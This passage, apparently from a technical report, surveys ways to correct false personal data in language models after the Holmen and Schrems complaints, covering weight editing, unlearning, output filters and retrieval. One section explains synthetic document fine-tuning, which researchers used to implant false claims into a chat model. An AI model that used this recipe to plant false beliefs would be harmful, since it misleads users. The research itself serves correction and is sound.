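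The same number therefore determines both the edit's intended effect on reworded questions and its unintended effect on questions about other people. When $C$ is the identity, an edit that reaches a reworded question with a cosine of 0.7 also reaches the namesake equally strongly.

A more realistic $C$ greatly reduces spillage but also somewhat reduces carry-over. Suppose 0.7 of the edited key's product with itself, which is 1, comes from a direction that the keys for all people called Holmen share, and 0.3 comes from directions particular to this Holmen. The reworded question's product with the edited key is 0.9, of which 0.7 is shared and 0.2 is particular. The namesake's product is 0.7, all of it shared. If $C$ gives the shared direction seven times the weight of the others, its inverse divides the shared part by seven. The edited key's total becomes 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the reworded question's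 becomes 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the namesake's becomes 0.1. The reworded question now receives 75 percent of the change instead of 90 percent, and the namesake receives 25 percent instead of 70 percent.

In models of this kind, later tokens do not affect a token's vector, so words after the name cannot alter the key. "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is" and "Arve Hjalmar Holmen has three" give the same key at "Holmen", provided the same text comes before the name. But a question about "the father from Trondheim whose sons were found in a pond" never produces that key. An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that editing the Space Needle's location does not change what the model gives as Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a second edit. Similarly, an edit keyed to Holmen's name might not stop the model from answering "Holmen" when a user asks which Norwegian murdered his sons.

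The percentages describe the output of one layer, and later layers can turn 70 percent of a change into a different answer or no visible difference. To measure the effect on answers, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, each with reworded questions and questions about similar subjects whose answers should not change. After a ROME edit to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9 percent of the original questions and 99.1 percent of the reworded ones. For similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 78.9 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent before any edit.

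The ROME paper also tested fine-tuning one layer on the new statement. Without a limit on how far the weights could move, this succeeded on 96.6 percent of reworded questions, but the correct answer stayed more probable than the new one for only 10.3 percent of similar subjects. With a limit, the figures were 47.9 and 78.6 percent. ROME avoided this trade-off, at least on this measure. The measure is lenient because it only compares the probabilities of two given answers, and a model could still write something else.

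Carry-over can also produce new falsehoods. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. The edited model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. The researchers warn that even after a successful edit, a model will produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. In an experiment, such claims show that the edit has spread beyond its original wording, but a person named in them could file a second complaint.

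### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and learned editors

ROME edits one fact at a time, so a company with many complainants would need many edits. MEMIT, from largely the same group, inserts thousands of associations at once. It solves one least-squares problem for the whole batch, balancing errors on the new associations against errors on old ones, and spreads the change over several layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) say in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for a single fact, this spreading is the only difference between MEMIT and ROME.

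AlphaEdit adds a guarantee for a sample of keys that should keep their values. Collect those keys in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$, a matrix that removes every direction the preserved keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. The method then applies $\Delta P$ to the weights, where $\Delta$ is the change it calculates. For any preserved key $k$,

$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk,$$

so the layer's output for that key stays the same. In practice the preserved keys point at least slightly in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit ignores the directions they barely use, and the protection is approximate.

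In the Holmen example, suppose the projection removes the direction that all Holmens share. Only the particular part of the edited key remains, which is 0.3. The reworded question has 0.2 left, or 67 percent as much. The namesake has nothing left, so it receives no change. The table gives the share of the change that reaches each key.

| Key | Cosine with the edited key | $C$ = identity | Shared direction weighted sevenfold in $C$ | Shared direction projected out |
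|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmen, edited question | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Holmen, reworded question | 0.9 | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Namesake | 0.7 | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| Unrelated subject | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A preserved sample protects other people only as far as it covers the directions their keys use. A namesake whose key also overlaps with the part of the key particular to Holmen would still receive some of the change. If the sample covered every direction in Holmen's key, no direction would be left for the edit to use. The projection also protects only the old keys, so later changes to the model can gradually undo the edit.

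MEND belongs to a different family of methods, which use a second, smaller network to calculate the change. Ordinary fine-tuning would compute a gradient for the new answer, the direction in which each weight should move to make that answer more probable. Applying the gradient from one example directly tends either to do too little or to affect too much. MEND's editor network converts a compact form of the gradient into a better change. Its developers first train it on many practice edits, rewarding changes that carry over to reworded questions and leave unrelated answers alone. After that, an edit requires only a question and the desired answer.

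Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, found that MEND did worse than ROME on a test set of their own. After MEND edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the original on 53.6 percent of reworded questions, and the correct answer remained more probable than the new one for 53.9 percent of similar subjects. After the Curie edit, the model gave medicine as Curie's field but still wrote that he had worked with a physicist to discover the neutron. It also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. MEND dates from 2021. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, as representative of current practice. They place RLEdit and UltraEdit in or near MEND's family.

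All of these methods change the model's own weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) contrast them with methods that store the new information in extra components or an external memory. They report that direct changes to the weights consistently damage the model's other abilities.

### Whether it helps to find the fact first

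ROME's developers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. One would expect a fact to be easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-J with 652 facts from CounterFact. For each fact, they traced how strongly each layer was involved in producing the right answer, then edited the fact at nine layers and recorded how much each edit raised the new answer's probability.

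The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to 94.8 percent.

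Tracing may have had little left to explain in the ROME results, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer except the last, and most of the variation probably came from failures there. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, so knowing where a fact was stored didn't help to erase it either.

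An edit in one layer may be able to override information that the model builds up in other layers. A successful edit therefore does not show a regulator that the developer found the false claim in the weights, let alone removed it.

Later studies mostly support the finding, and some help explain it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three wordings the researchers used. The paper gives only a few examples, but if a fact's traced location moves this much, it is a poor guide to which single layer to edit.

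Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that a developer hardly needs to locate individual facts. On three models and several test sets, editing a whole set of facts at one fixed layer usually worked almost as well as editing each fact at its own best layer, found by trying every layer. With Llama 2 on CounterFact, the fixed layer scored 99.95 percent and the best individual layers 100 percent. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical statements and so the closest to Holmen's case. On GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 83 percent on that set, the best individual layers 89 percent, and the layer chosen by causal tracing 69 percent.

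The result may depend on the type of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because editing worked well across a much broader range of layers than tracing picked out.

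In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in the model. They studied a general tendency to answer truthfully rather than single facts. An earlier method had picked out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step, as the apparent location of truthfulness. The best possible change at those heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but the best change at 16 randomly chosen heads was often just as effective. When Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time, five achieved the same effect alone.

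The main evidence on the other side comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that editing the parts it identified often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They argue that tracing tends to find the parts that turn stored information into an answer, and that an editor should instead change the earlier layers that look the information up. To find these layers for a set of athletes and their sports, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. They then fine-tuned only the layers where the probes' accuracy at identifying the sport rose fastest.

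When they asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, these edits gave the new answer more often than edits at any other location, by more than 40 percent. The old answers were also harder to bring back. After a little retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, about 20 percent of the old answers for the other half returned, compared with up to 63 percent when causal tracing had chosen the location. This retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others the old answers came back either too easily or hardly at all, no matter which location they had edited.

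The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies measure success differently. An editor can make the model give a new answer to a particular question by changing any of many layers. The choice of layers seems to matter more for changing the information behind the answer, though causal tracing is a bad way to choose them. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and traces a fact to individual features, which are patterns of activity that ideally each represent one concept. More than three quarters of the selected features were at the last token of either the prompt or the subject's name, which fits the idea that the end of a name is important. However, *SCAN* adds its correction to the model's activity while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

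### Writing a world in which the claim is true

In synthetic document fine-tuning, the developer generates thousands of texts that treat the desired claim as true and trains the model on them, much as it was pretrained on web pages. The developer doesn't need a theory of where the model stores the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this method, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. They implanted false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. A correction would use the same steps with a true claim.

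The developer first writes a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. The context adds details that the claim alone leaves out. If the claim is that bakers use 450°F, for example, the context can explain how long a cake takes at that temperature and why it doesn't burn. A second language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with ideas for each type, and writes the documents. Finally, it critiques and revises them, which improves the results, though a second round of revision brought no further improvement.

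Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim and put a short made-up tag at the start of every document. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the chat model using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights.

Without the tag and the web text, the model brings up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. One claim concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained only on the synthetic documents could mention Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. This happens because nearly every document in the set is about the same subject, so training can reduce the model's errors by making that subject more probable everywhere.

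Training on ordinary web pages counteracts this by correcting the model when it wrongly brings up Relyvrio. The tag helps the model distinguish the documents from ordinary web pages. The training program masks the tag, meaning that it leaves the tag's tokens out when it scores the model's predictions. The model therefore doesn't learn to write the tag, but it can learn that Relyvrio is likely to come up after one. Users never type the tag, so the model mostly doesn't show the extra tendency to bring up Relyvrio, but it can still use what the documents say about the drug when someone asks.

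The model adopted the claim less well on some tests when Slocum and colleagues kept the tag but let the training program score it instead of masking it. Even the full method left the model mentioning the subject somewhat more often than before. This would be a nuisance if the subject were a drug, but it could harm Holmen. A model that mentioned him in conversations about Norwegian fathers would draw attention to the man the edit was meant to protect, even if everything it wrote about him was true.

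Simple rewordings of the universe context worked about as well as varied documents when the questions were direct, but much less well when the questions depended on the claim indirectly. Consistency and a clear statement of the claim mattered more than realism. Replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones made no difference. The implanted claim typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Writing all 40,000 cost about $80 per claim with one of Anthropic's smaller models and $16 with one of OpenAI's. These prices exclude training, but they suggest that the cost of writing the documents would not be much of an obstacle, even for a single complainant.

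Slocum and colleagues also compared the recipe with AlphaEdit and found that the documents often produced a deeper change, except where a claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world. AlphaEdit was at a practical disadvantage because it needs each fact as a short sentence with a subject, an old ending and a new one, so they had to split every universe context into many such sentences. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the year, state and topic fixes this, but then the key represents the whole phrase and not just the subject. The murder story about Holmen, with its victims, pond, trial and sentence, would cause the same difficulty.

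### What a correction for Holmen would need

Schrems's birthday suits the direct editing methods well. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a subject ("Max Schrems"), the beginning of a sentence ("was born on") and a new ending (the date he supplies). MEND needs a question, with the same date as the answer.

A sentence that begins "Arve Hjalmar Holmen was convicted of" has no obvious new ending, because it already assumes a conviction. An editor could make the model continue with "nothing", but might then have to edit the model's claims about the prison sentence, the attempted murder and the deaths of the two boys separately. The editor could instead supply a harmless description, such as "is a private citizen from Trondheim". If a user then asked for more, the model might make up the rest, as in the Curie example.

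The erasure that Hase and colleagues tested only lowers the probability of the old ending, so it doesn't require a new one. It would make "murder" less probable after Holmen's name, but it wouldn't determine the replacement, which could be a different crime. If the model made the story up, there may also be no stable old answer to suppress.

A direct editor could instead link his name to the answer that the model has no reliable information about him. This would work like a name filter inside the weights, with the same risk of blocking harmless requests. It might also affect answers about other people called Holmen. MEND's editor network would probably need to be trained on edits where this is the right answer. CounterFact is little help in predicting how well this would work, because every edit in it replaces one definite answer with another.

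Synthetic documents make it easier to express that something never happened. The universe context could describe a man in Trondheim who has three living sons and has never been accused of a crime. But 40,000 documents need more material than that, and the model generating them would add made-up employers, neighbours and hobbies. OpenAI would then be training its model on new inaccurate personal data to correct the old. It could restrict the documents to the few facts Holmen has confirmed, but they would then consist largely of denials that he killed anyone, which would keep his name next to the accusation.

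Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations can work as well as documents, provided the model is trained on both the user's messages and the replies. OpenAI could write conversations in which users ask about many people with no public profile and the model replies that it has no reliable information. Holmen would need to appear in only a few of them, or in none if the model learned to reply the same way about names outside the training set.

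## Retraining, unlearning, filters and retrieval

Knowledge editing modifies the existing model. A developer could instead train a new model on corrected text. With less computation, the developer could train the old model further until it stops producing the false claim (unlearning), intercept the claim before it reaches the user (an output filter), or give the model the correct fact whenever someone asks about it (retrieval).

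### Retraining

The developer takes the training text, deletes or corrects every passage that contains the false claim, and trains a new model from scratch. A passage that was never in the training text cannot have affected the weights, so researchers treat the retrained model as the reference standard for unlearning. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, define the standard in terms of probability, because training involves chance. Let $D$ be the training text, $D_f$ the part to forget, and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure. Training twice on the same text gives two different models, so $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$ stands for a range of possible models, some likelier than others. An unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ is exact if

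$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D_f) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f),$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Matching the retrained model's answers on a list of test questions does not meet this definition.

Retraining is often prohibitively expensive, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, partly because the developer has to discard all the training it has already paid for. Thousands of people might request removals from the same model, so a developer could have to retrain many times even if it handled the requests in batches. Some training procedures reduce how much retraining is needed while keeping the same guarantee, but the developer must adopt them before training the original model.

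The developer also has to decide which texts to remove. If the complaint concerns a photograph, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the developer should also delete family photos, or pictures with the person in the background. A wrong birthday raises the same problem, because it could be stated in a biography or implied by a news item that congratulates Schrems on the wrong day without giving a date.

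Whether any of this would help depends on what the training text contained. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces models' false statements back to their training text and sorts them by whether that text contains the correct fact, an incorrect or out-of-context one, or neither. The correct and incorrect facts can both be present, as when news articles say that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites say Kenya. Correcting the training text has a clear target only where it contains the error. If it contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong, there may be nothing to delete, although adding more copies of the correct fact might help.

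Deletion alone might not help Schrems. If OpenAI removed every page with the wrong date and no page with the right one remained, his birthday would be absent from the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that base models get such facts wrong, so the retrained model would probably guess. To correct the date, OpenAI would have to include the right one in the training text more than once.

In Holmen's case, the training data may never have contained a text to delete, and a new model could generate the same kind of story. Bogen and colleagues describe two similar cases. A developer can remove a phone number from the training text and retrain, but the new model may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures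 were people's own photographs that included him.

Chance also makes the result hard to interpret. If a retrained model no longer called Holmen a murderer, the deletion might not be the reason, because a model trained on the unchanged text might also have stopped making the claim. To find out, OpenAI would have to train several models with the deletion and several without it, which nobody is likely to pay for.

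### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims. One is to remove the influence of particular training data from the weights, which retraining achieves. The other is to suppress particular content in the model's output. Achieving one does not guarantee the other, since a model can state a claim that it never saw in training and can still retain a claim after it stops stating it.

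Bogen and colleagues think most unlearning methods for language models pursue the second aim. These methods make an output less likely but don't guarantee that the model can never produce it. In their view, the methods have more in common with alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer wants, than with forgetting.

Which aim matters more depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company trained on their medical records without permission wants the records' influence removed, even if the model never mentions them. Holmen objected to an output, the murder story. If that story came from general patterns, there is no particular data whose influence could be removed, and the developer may only be able to suppress the output or change how the model answers questions about unfamiliar people.

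### Three ways to unlearn

Ordinary training shifts the weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse. The developer supplies the texts to forget, perhaps a set of sentences with Schrems's wrong birthday, and shifts the weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts to forget.

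But this quantity has no minimum. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so further training can always lower it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple classifier that the updates do not shrink once the unwanted answer has become very improbable. Training keeps changing the weights long after the answer has been suppressed, and the model loses its ability to write. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model that had undergone gradient ascent answered a question about the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi with a row of Vs.

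Negative preference optimization (NPO) was designed by Zhang and colleagues to prevent this collapse. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO has only the rejected answer, which is the text to forget. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

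where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Each update is the same as in gradient ascent, except that NPO multiplies it by

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $w$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, $w$ drops to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. The updates therefore shrink as the model forgets the text. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $w$ stays near 1 for much longer and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

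Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the set is small, they can train a reference model without the authors to be forgotten. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, only one of the methods produced a model that resembled the reference model closely enough to pass a statistical test and kept most of its other abilities. That method combined NPO with ordinary training on the remaining authors.

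A third method, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity on a topic. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, RMU minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \left\| M_\theta(x_U) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\| M_\theta(x_R) - M_{\theta_0}(x_R) \right\|^2.$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the vector that the model computes for a text $x$ at one chosen layer, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The first term pushes the vectors for the texts to forget, $x_U$, toward a point at distance $c$ in a random direction $u$. The second term keeps the vectors for other texts, $x_R$, near their original values, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

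RMU can make a model much worse at a whole subject. Xu and colleagues report that it lowered one model's scores on questions about biological and cyber hazards while largely preserving its general knowledge. It is less suited to a complaint about one person, because scrambling the activity for texts about Holmen does not determine what the model then writes about him, which could be nonsense or another story. The second term protects only what the sample of other texts covers, so a developer would want that sample to include texts about Trondheim and other people called Holmen.

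These methods remain unreliable in 2026. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, point out that none of them has a fixed point at which a token counts as forgotten and the training leaves it alone. BLADE adds one. It spreads the probabilities for each token more evenly, and stops when

$$H(p) \geq \tau \log V,$$

where $H(p)$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In a test with four forgetting requests in a row on BBC news articles, BLADE remained stable and its strongest competitor collapsed. A company with a queue of complainants would be in much the same position.

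It is also hard to say which method is best. Xu and colleagues describe one comparison on TOFU in which the ranking changed when the researchers left a privacy measure out of the overall score. A method that strongly suppressed the unwanted answers came out ahead without that measure, but fell behind when it was included because the method's behavior differed too much from the retrained model's.

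### Why forgetting is not correcting

A model that has forgotten Schrems's wrong birthday still has to produce something when a user asks for the date. Zhang and colleagues consider it a good sign that their model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong names and details. This makes sense on their definition of success, because a model that had never seen those authors would also make things up. For Schrems, however, the result would be another wrong birthday. BLADE's more even probabilities could also give him a different birthday each time.

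Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 real people with Wikipedia pages. Llama 2, an older Meta model, could state some facts about each of them. The researchers wanted the model to stop revealing these facts without inventing new ones. After NPO, it declined to answer only 32 percent of the questions about these people. Its other answers contained a fabrication, a fact that should have been removed, or gibberish. When asked about the professions of Varchi, one of the 100 people, it wrote about Pope Benedict XVI.

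They also examined an earlier method from the paper *Who's Harry Potter*. It replaces the person's name in a text with another name, records which words the model then predicts, and trains the model to predict the same words after the original name. This breaks the link between the name and the facts, but the model tends to give a different biography instead. For example, it described Varchi as a Swiss-Italian mathematician who lived from 1684 to 1743. The model declined to answer 49 percent of the questions.

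Liu and colleagues raised this to 82 percent by improving the procedure, for example by explicitly telling the model to use what it knew about the substitute person. Averaging the predictions for 20 substitute names added only two more percentage points, although it reduced fabrication more clearly when the model had to forget just two people. A simplified example shows why averaging helps. For each name, the model might give a probability of 60 percent to some birthplace and 10 percent to the answer that it doesn't know. If the 20 birthplaces all differ, each has an average probability of 3 percent, while "I don't know" stays at 10 percent and becomes the most likely answer. The training took less than ten minutes on two graphics processors, so the computing time needed would hardly be an objection.

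Holmen needs this behavior, but the experiment does not show that the method would work for him. The method breaks the link between a person's name and the facts the model has learned about them, and Liu and colleagues tested it only on people about whom Llama 2 could already answer at least four questions correctly. A model that has learned almost nothing about Holmen has few such links to break. For Schrems, the method could stop the model from giving the wrong date, but the right date would have to come from an edit or another source.

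Some researchers try to unlearn fabrications themselves. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a dilemma in which aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, but after cautious unlearning the model may still replace the old fabrication with a new one. One team responded by training the model to fall back on an answer such as "I'm not sure". Most of these studies concern models that also process images, so there is much less evidence for text-only models.

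A single score for forgetting can hide hallucinations. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that recall and hallucination can move in opposite directions, so it scores correct recall, plausible but wrong statements, and unrelated or incoherent inventions separately. A regulator could not tell from a low score for recalling the old birthday whether the model now declines to answer or gives a new date.

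### Filters on names and filters on claims

An output filter checks the model's answer against a rule, then passes, blocks or alters it, without changing the weights. Some systems also check the user's question before it reaches the model.

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a particular name. OpenAI told Schrems that it could block the wrong birthday only by blocking everything about him, and this is true of a name filter, which would block his profession along with his birthday. A filter could instead block only text that combines his name with the wrong date. It would have to recognize that date in words and figures, in every language, and preferably when it is implied by remarks about his age or star sign. The model might also produce a different wrong date, so a better filter would block every birthday except the right one. OpenAI would need the right date to build that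 filter, and could then have the filter insert the date rather than just block wrong ones.

OpenAI's answer therefore seems to reflect which filter it was willing to use more than what filters can do. According to noyb, the company also argued that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". That is a fair point about models, but a filter for one man's birthday does not require a generally accurate model.

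A filter on claims suits Holmen less well. His searches produced several different false stories, and a filter that blocked only the claim that he murdered two sons would miss a claim that he robbed a bank. OpenAI could block any statement that he committed a crime, probably by using a second model to check each answer. That model would have to catch accusations in any wording without blocking accurate summaries of his complaint, and it would make some mistakes of both kinds.

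A system also usually has to keep information about whatever it blocks, as Bogen and colleagues point out. To stop ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer, OpenAI would have to store his name and the accusation somewhere in the filter, or train the second model on them. Someone who wants the company to stop processing the false claim may find this hard to accept.

Developers can also put the rule in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Liu and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer as if it had never known certain people. It complied when asked about Varchi, one of those people, but it also denied having any information about the town of Montevarchi or Donald Trump's television show.

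In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, and Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly about false accusations ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The filter affected everyone who shared a blocked name. It also drew attention to the people it was presumably meant to protect, because outsiders began to guess why each name was blocked.

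The CNIL warns that blacklists can enable this kind of guessing. If a developer does keep one, the CNIL wants the developer to secure it and assess how much the filter helps outsiders identify the people who objected. An error message in place of a name immediately reveals that the person objected. A filter that silently replaced a wrong birthday with the right one would be much harder to notice.

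EU law has accepted suppression before. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. As Bogen and colleagues explain, Google had to keep the links out of searches for the requester's name in EU countries, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Its measures had to prevent users from reaching the links or at least "seriously discourage" them. This standard is lower than the CNIL's requirement that nobody can circumvent a filter, and perhaps more realistic for chatbots.

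### Supplying the right fact when someone asks

Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system adds relevant text to the user's question, either from the web or from an external memory, a store of corrections that the developer maintains.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes an external memory called LightEdit. The developer stores each correction as a short statement, such as one giving Schrems's correct birthday. When a question arrives, a search program fetches the statements most similar to it. A small classifier then estimates the probability that each statement is relevant, and the system places those that score above 50 percent before the question.

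Even with the correction in front of the question, the model may still favor the old answer, so LightEdit also lowers the probability of that answer's first token. For example, if the model gives the wrong month a probability of 50 percent and the right month 40 percent, halving the wrong month's probability makes the right one more likely.

If the classifier selects nothing, the question goes to the unchanged model, which can give the old answer. Jung and colleagues tested LightEdit on CounterFact, a set of false statements that ROME's developers built. LightEdit gave the new answer to 99.7 percent of the original questions but only 81.4 percent of the reworded ones. In the remaining cases, the classifier may have failed to select the correction, or the model may not have used it.

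For Schrems, an external memory is probably the simplest way to correct what users read. A clerk can find his entry in the database and change it, and the CNIL notes that companies can comply with requests about an attached database even when they cannot do so for the weights. LightEdit suits Holmen's case less well, because it must be given the old answer to make less probable, and the model had several. A simpler memory could still hold a sentence saying that Holmen has never been accused of a crime, or that the company has no reliable information about him.

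With web search, nobody has to write a correction, but the developer has less control over the text that reaches the model. The system might find Schrems's real birthday on one page and the wrong one on another. For Holmen, it may find news articles about his complaint, and a model that never learned the murder story can still repeat it from one of them. Other researchers, cited by Bogen and colleagues, use the word "ununlearning" for cases where information a developer has removed from a model returns through text that someone supplies.

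The supplied text can also contradict what a model learned in training. Liu and colleagues mention a 2021 finding that language models tend to rely too much on their training in such cases. Developers have since trained models to work with search results, so the problem is probably smaller now. But a regulator still cannot assume that a correction reaches the user just because the system retrieved it.

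Neither kind of retrieval changes the answer when it is turned off. A user who disables search, or a company that builds a product on the same model without OpenAI's search or memory, will get whatever answer the weights produce.

Retrieval also creates more places where an error can remain. Xu and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes a person's old address from its records but still has it in a profile summary and a saved answer. If OpenAI stored the right birthday for Schrems, it would also have to clear any saved answers with the wrong one, or some users would still receive the wrong date.

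## Whether a correction holds when the question changes

Suppose OpenAI edits Schrems's real birthday into a model, then asks for the date in the exact words used for the edit and gets the right answer. The edit had some effect, but users will phrase the question differently, ask it in German, or ask something that depends on the date, such as his age. Researchers have tested edited models on several such variations, and success usually falls as the question differs more from the original.

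### What counts as a right answer

Most studies report two percentages. Suppose a developer makes $n$ edits, where edit $i$ uses the question $x_i$ and the new answer $y_i$, and let $f'(x)$ be the edited model's answer to a question $x$. Edit success is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the original question:

$$\text{edit success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i)=y_i\right].$$

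The term in the sum is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Paraphrase success uses a reworded question $x_i'$ instead:

$$\text{paraphrase success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(x_i')=y_i\right].$$

For example, $x_i$ could be "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and $x_i'$ could be "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"

Whether a correction appears to hold depends heavily on how researchers obtain the edited model's answer, $f'(x)$. ROME's developers compared only the probabilities of the old and new answers. Many later studies use teacher forcing, in which the testing program gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only its choice of the next token.

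One question in the test set of Gu and colleagues asks who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The right answer is John Russell Hind, but the model answers "Aubert" when it generates text on its own. For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token. Under teacher forcing, the program marks the model's first token as wrong, replaces it with "John" and has the model continue. The model may then pick "Russell", and after "John Russell" it probably picks "Hind", who discovered many asteroids. If the test gives credit for each matching token, the model scores 67 percent even though its own answer was wrong.

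This effect depends on partial credit. A model that picks every token correctly when given the correct tokens before it would also write the whole answer by itself, at least if it always picks the most probable token. But the test would still cut the answer off at the correct length, so anything the model wrote after that would not count.

### How much the scoring matters

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the effect of these choices. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering tests, and for each model they used only the questions it had answered wrongly before the edit, so the edits corrected real errors. With the usual scoring, edit success averaged 95.6 percent across three models and up to six editing methods. When the models wrote their own answers and a second model judged them, the average fell to 38.9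 percent (38.5 percent for Llama 2, the figure the paper highlights). Average success on paraphrased questions fell from 77.9 to 35.1 percent.

These averages include GRACE and WISE, two methods that keep edits in added components and did very badly. ROME did much better on Llama 3, with 69.1 percent edit success and 57.0 percent paraphrase success. The original ROME paper reported a much higher paraphrase success, 99.1 percent, but it used a different model and the more lenient comparison of probabilities.

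Yang and colleagues changed the choices one at a time, on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3, to find out which mattered most. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
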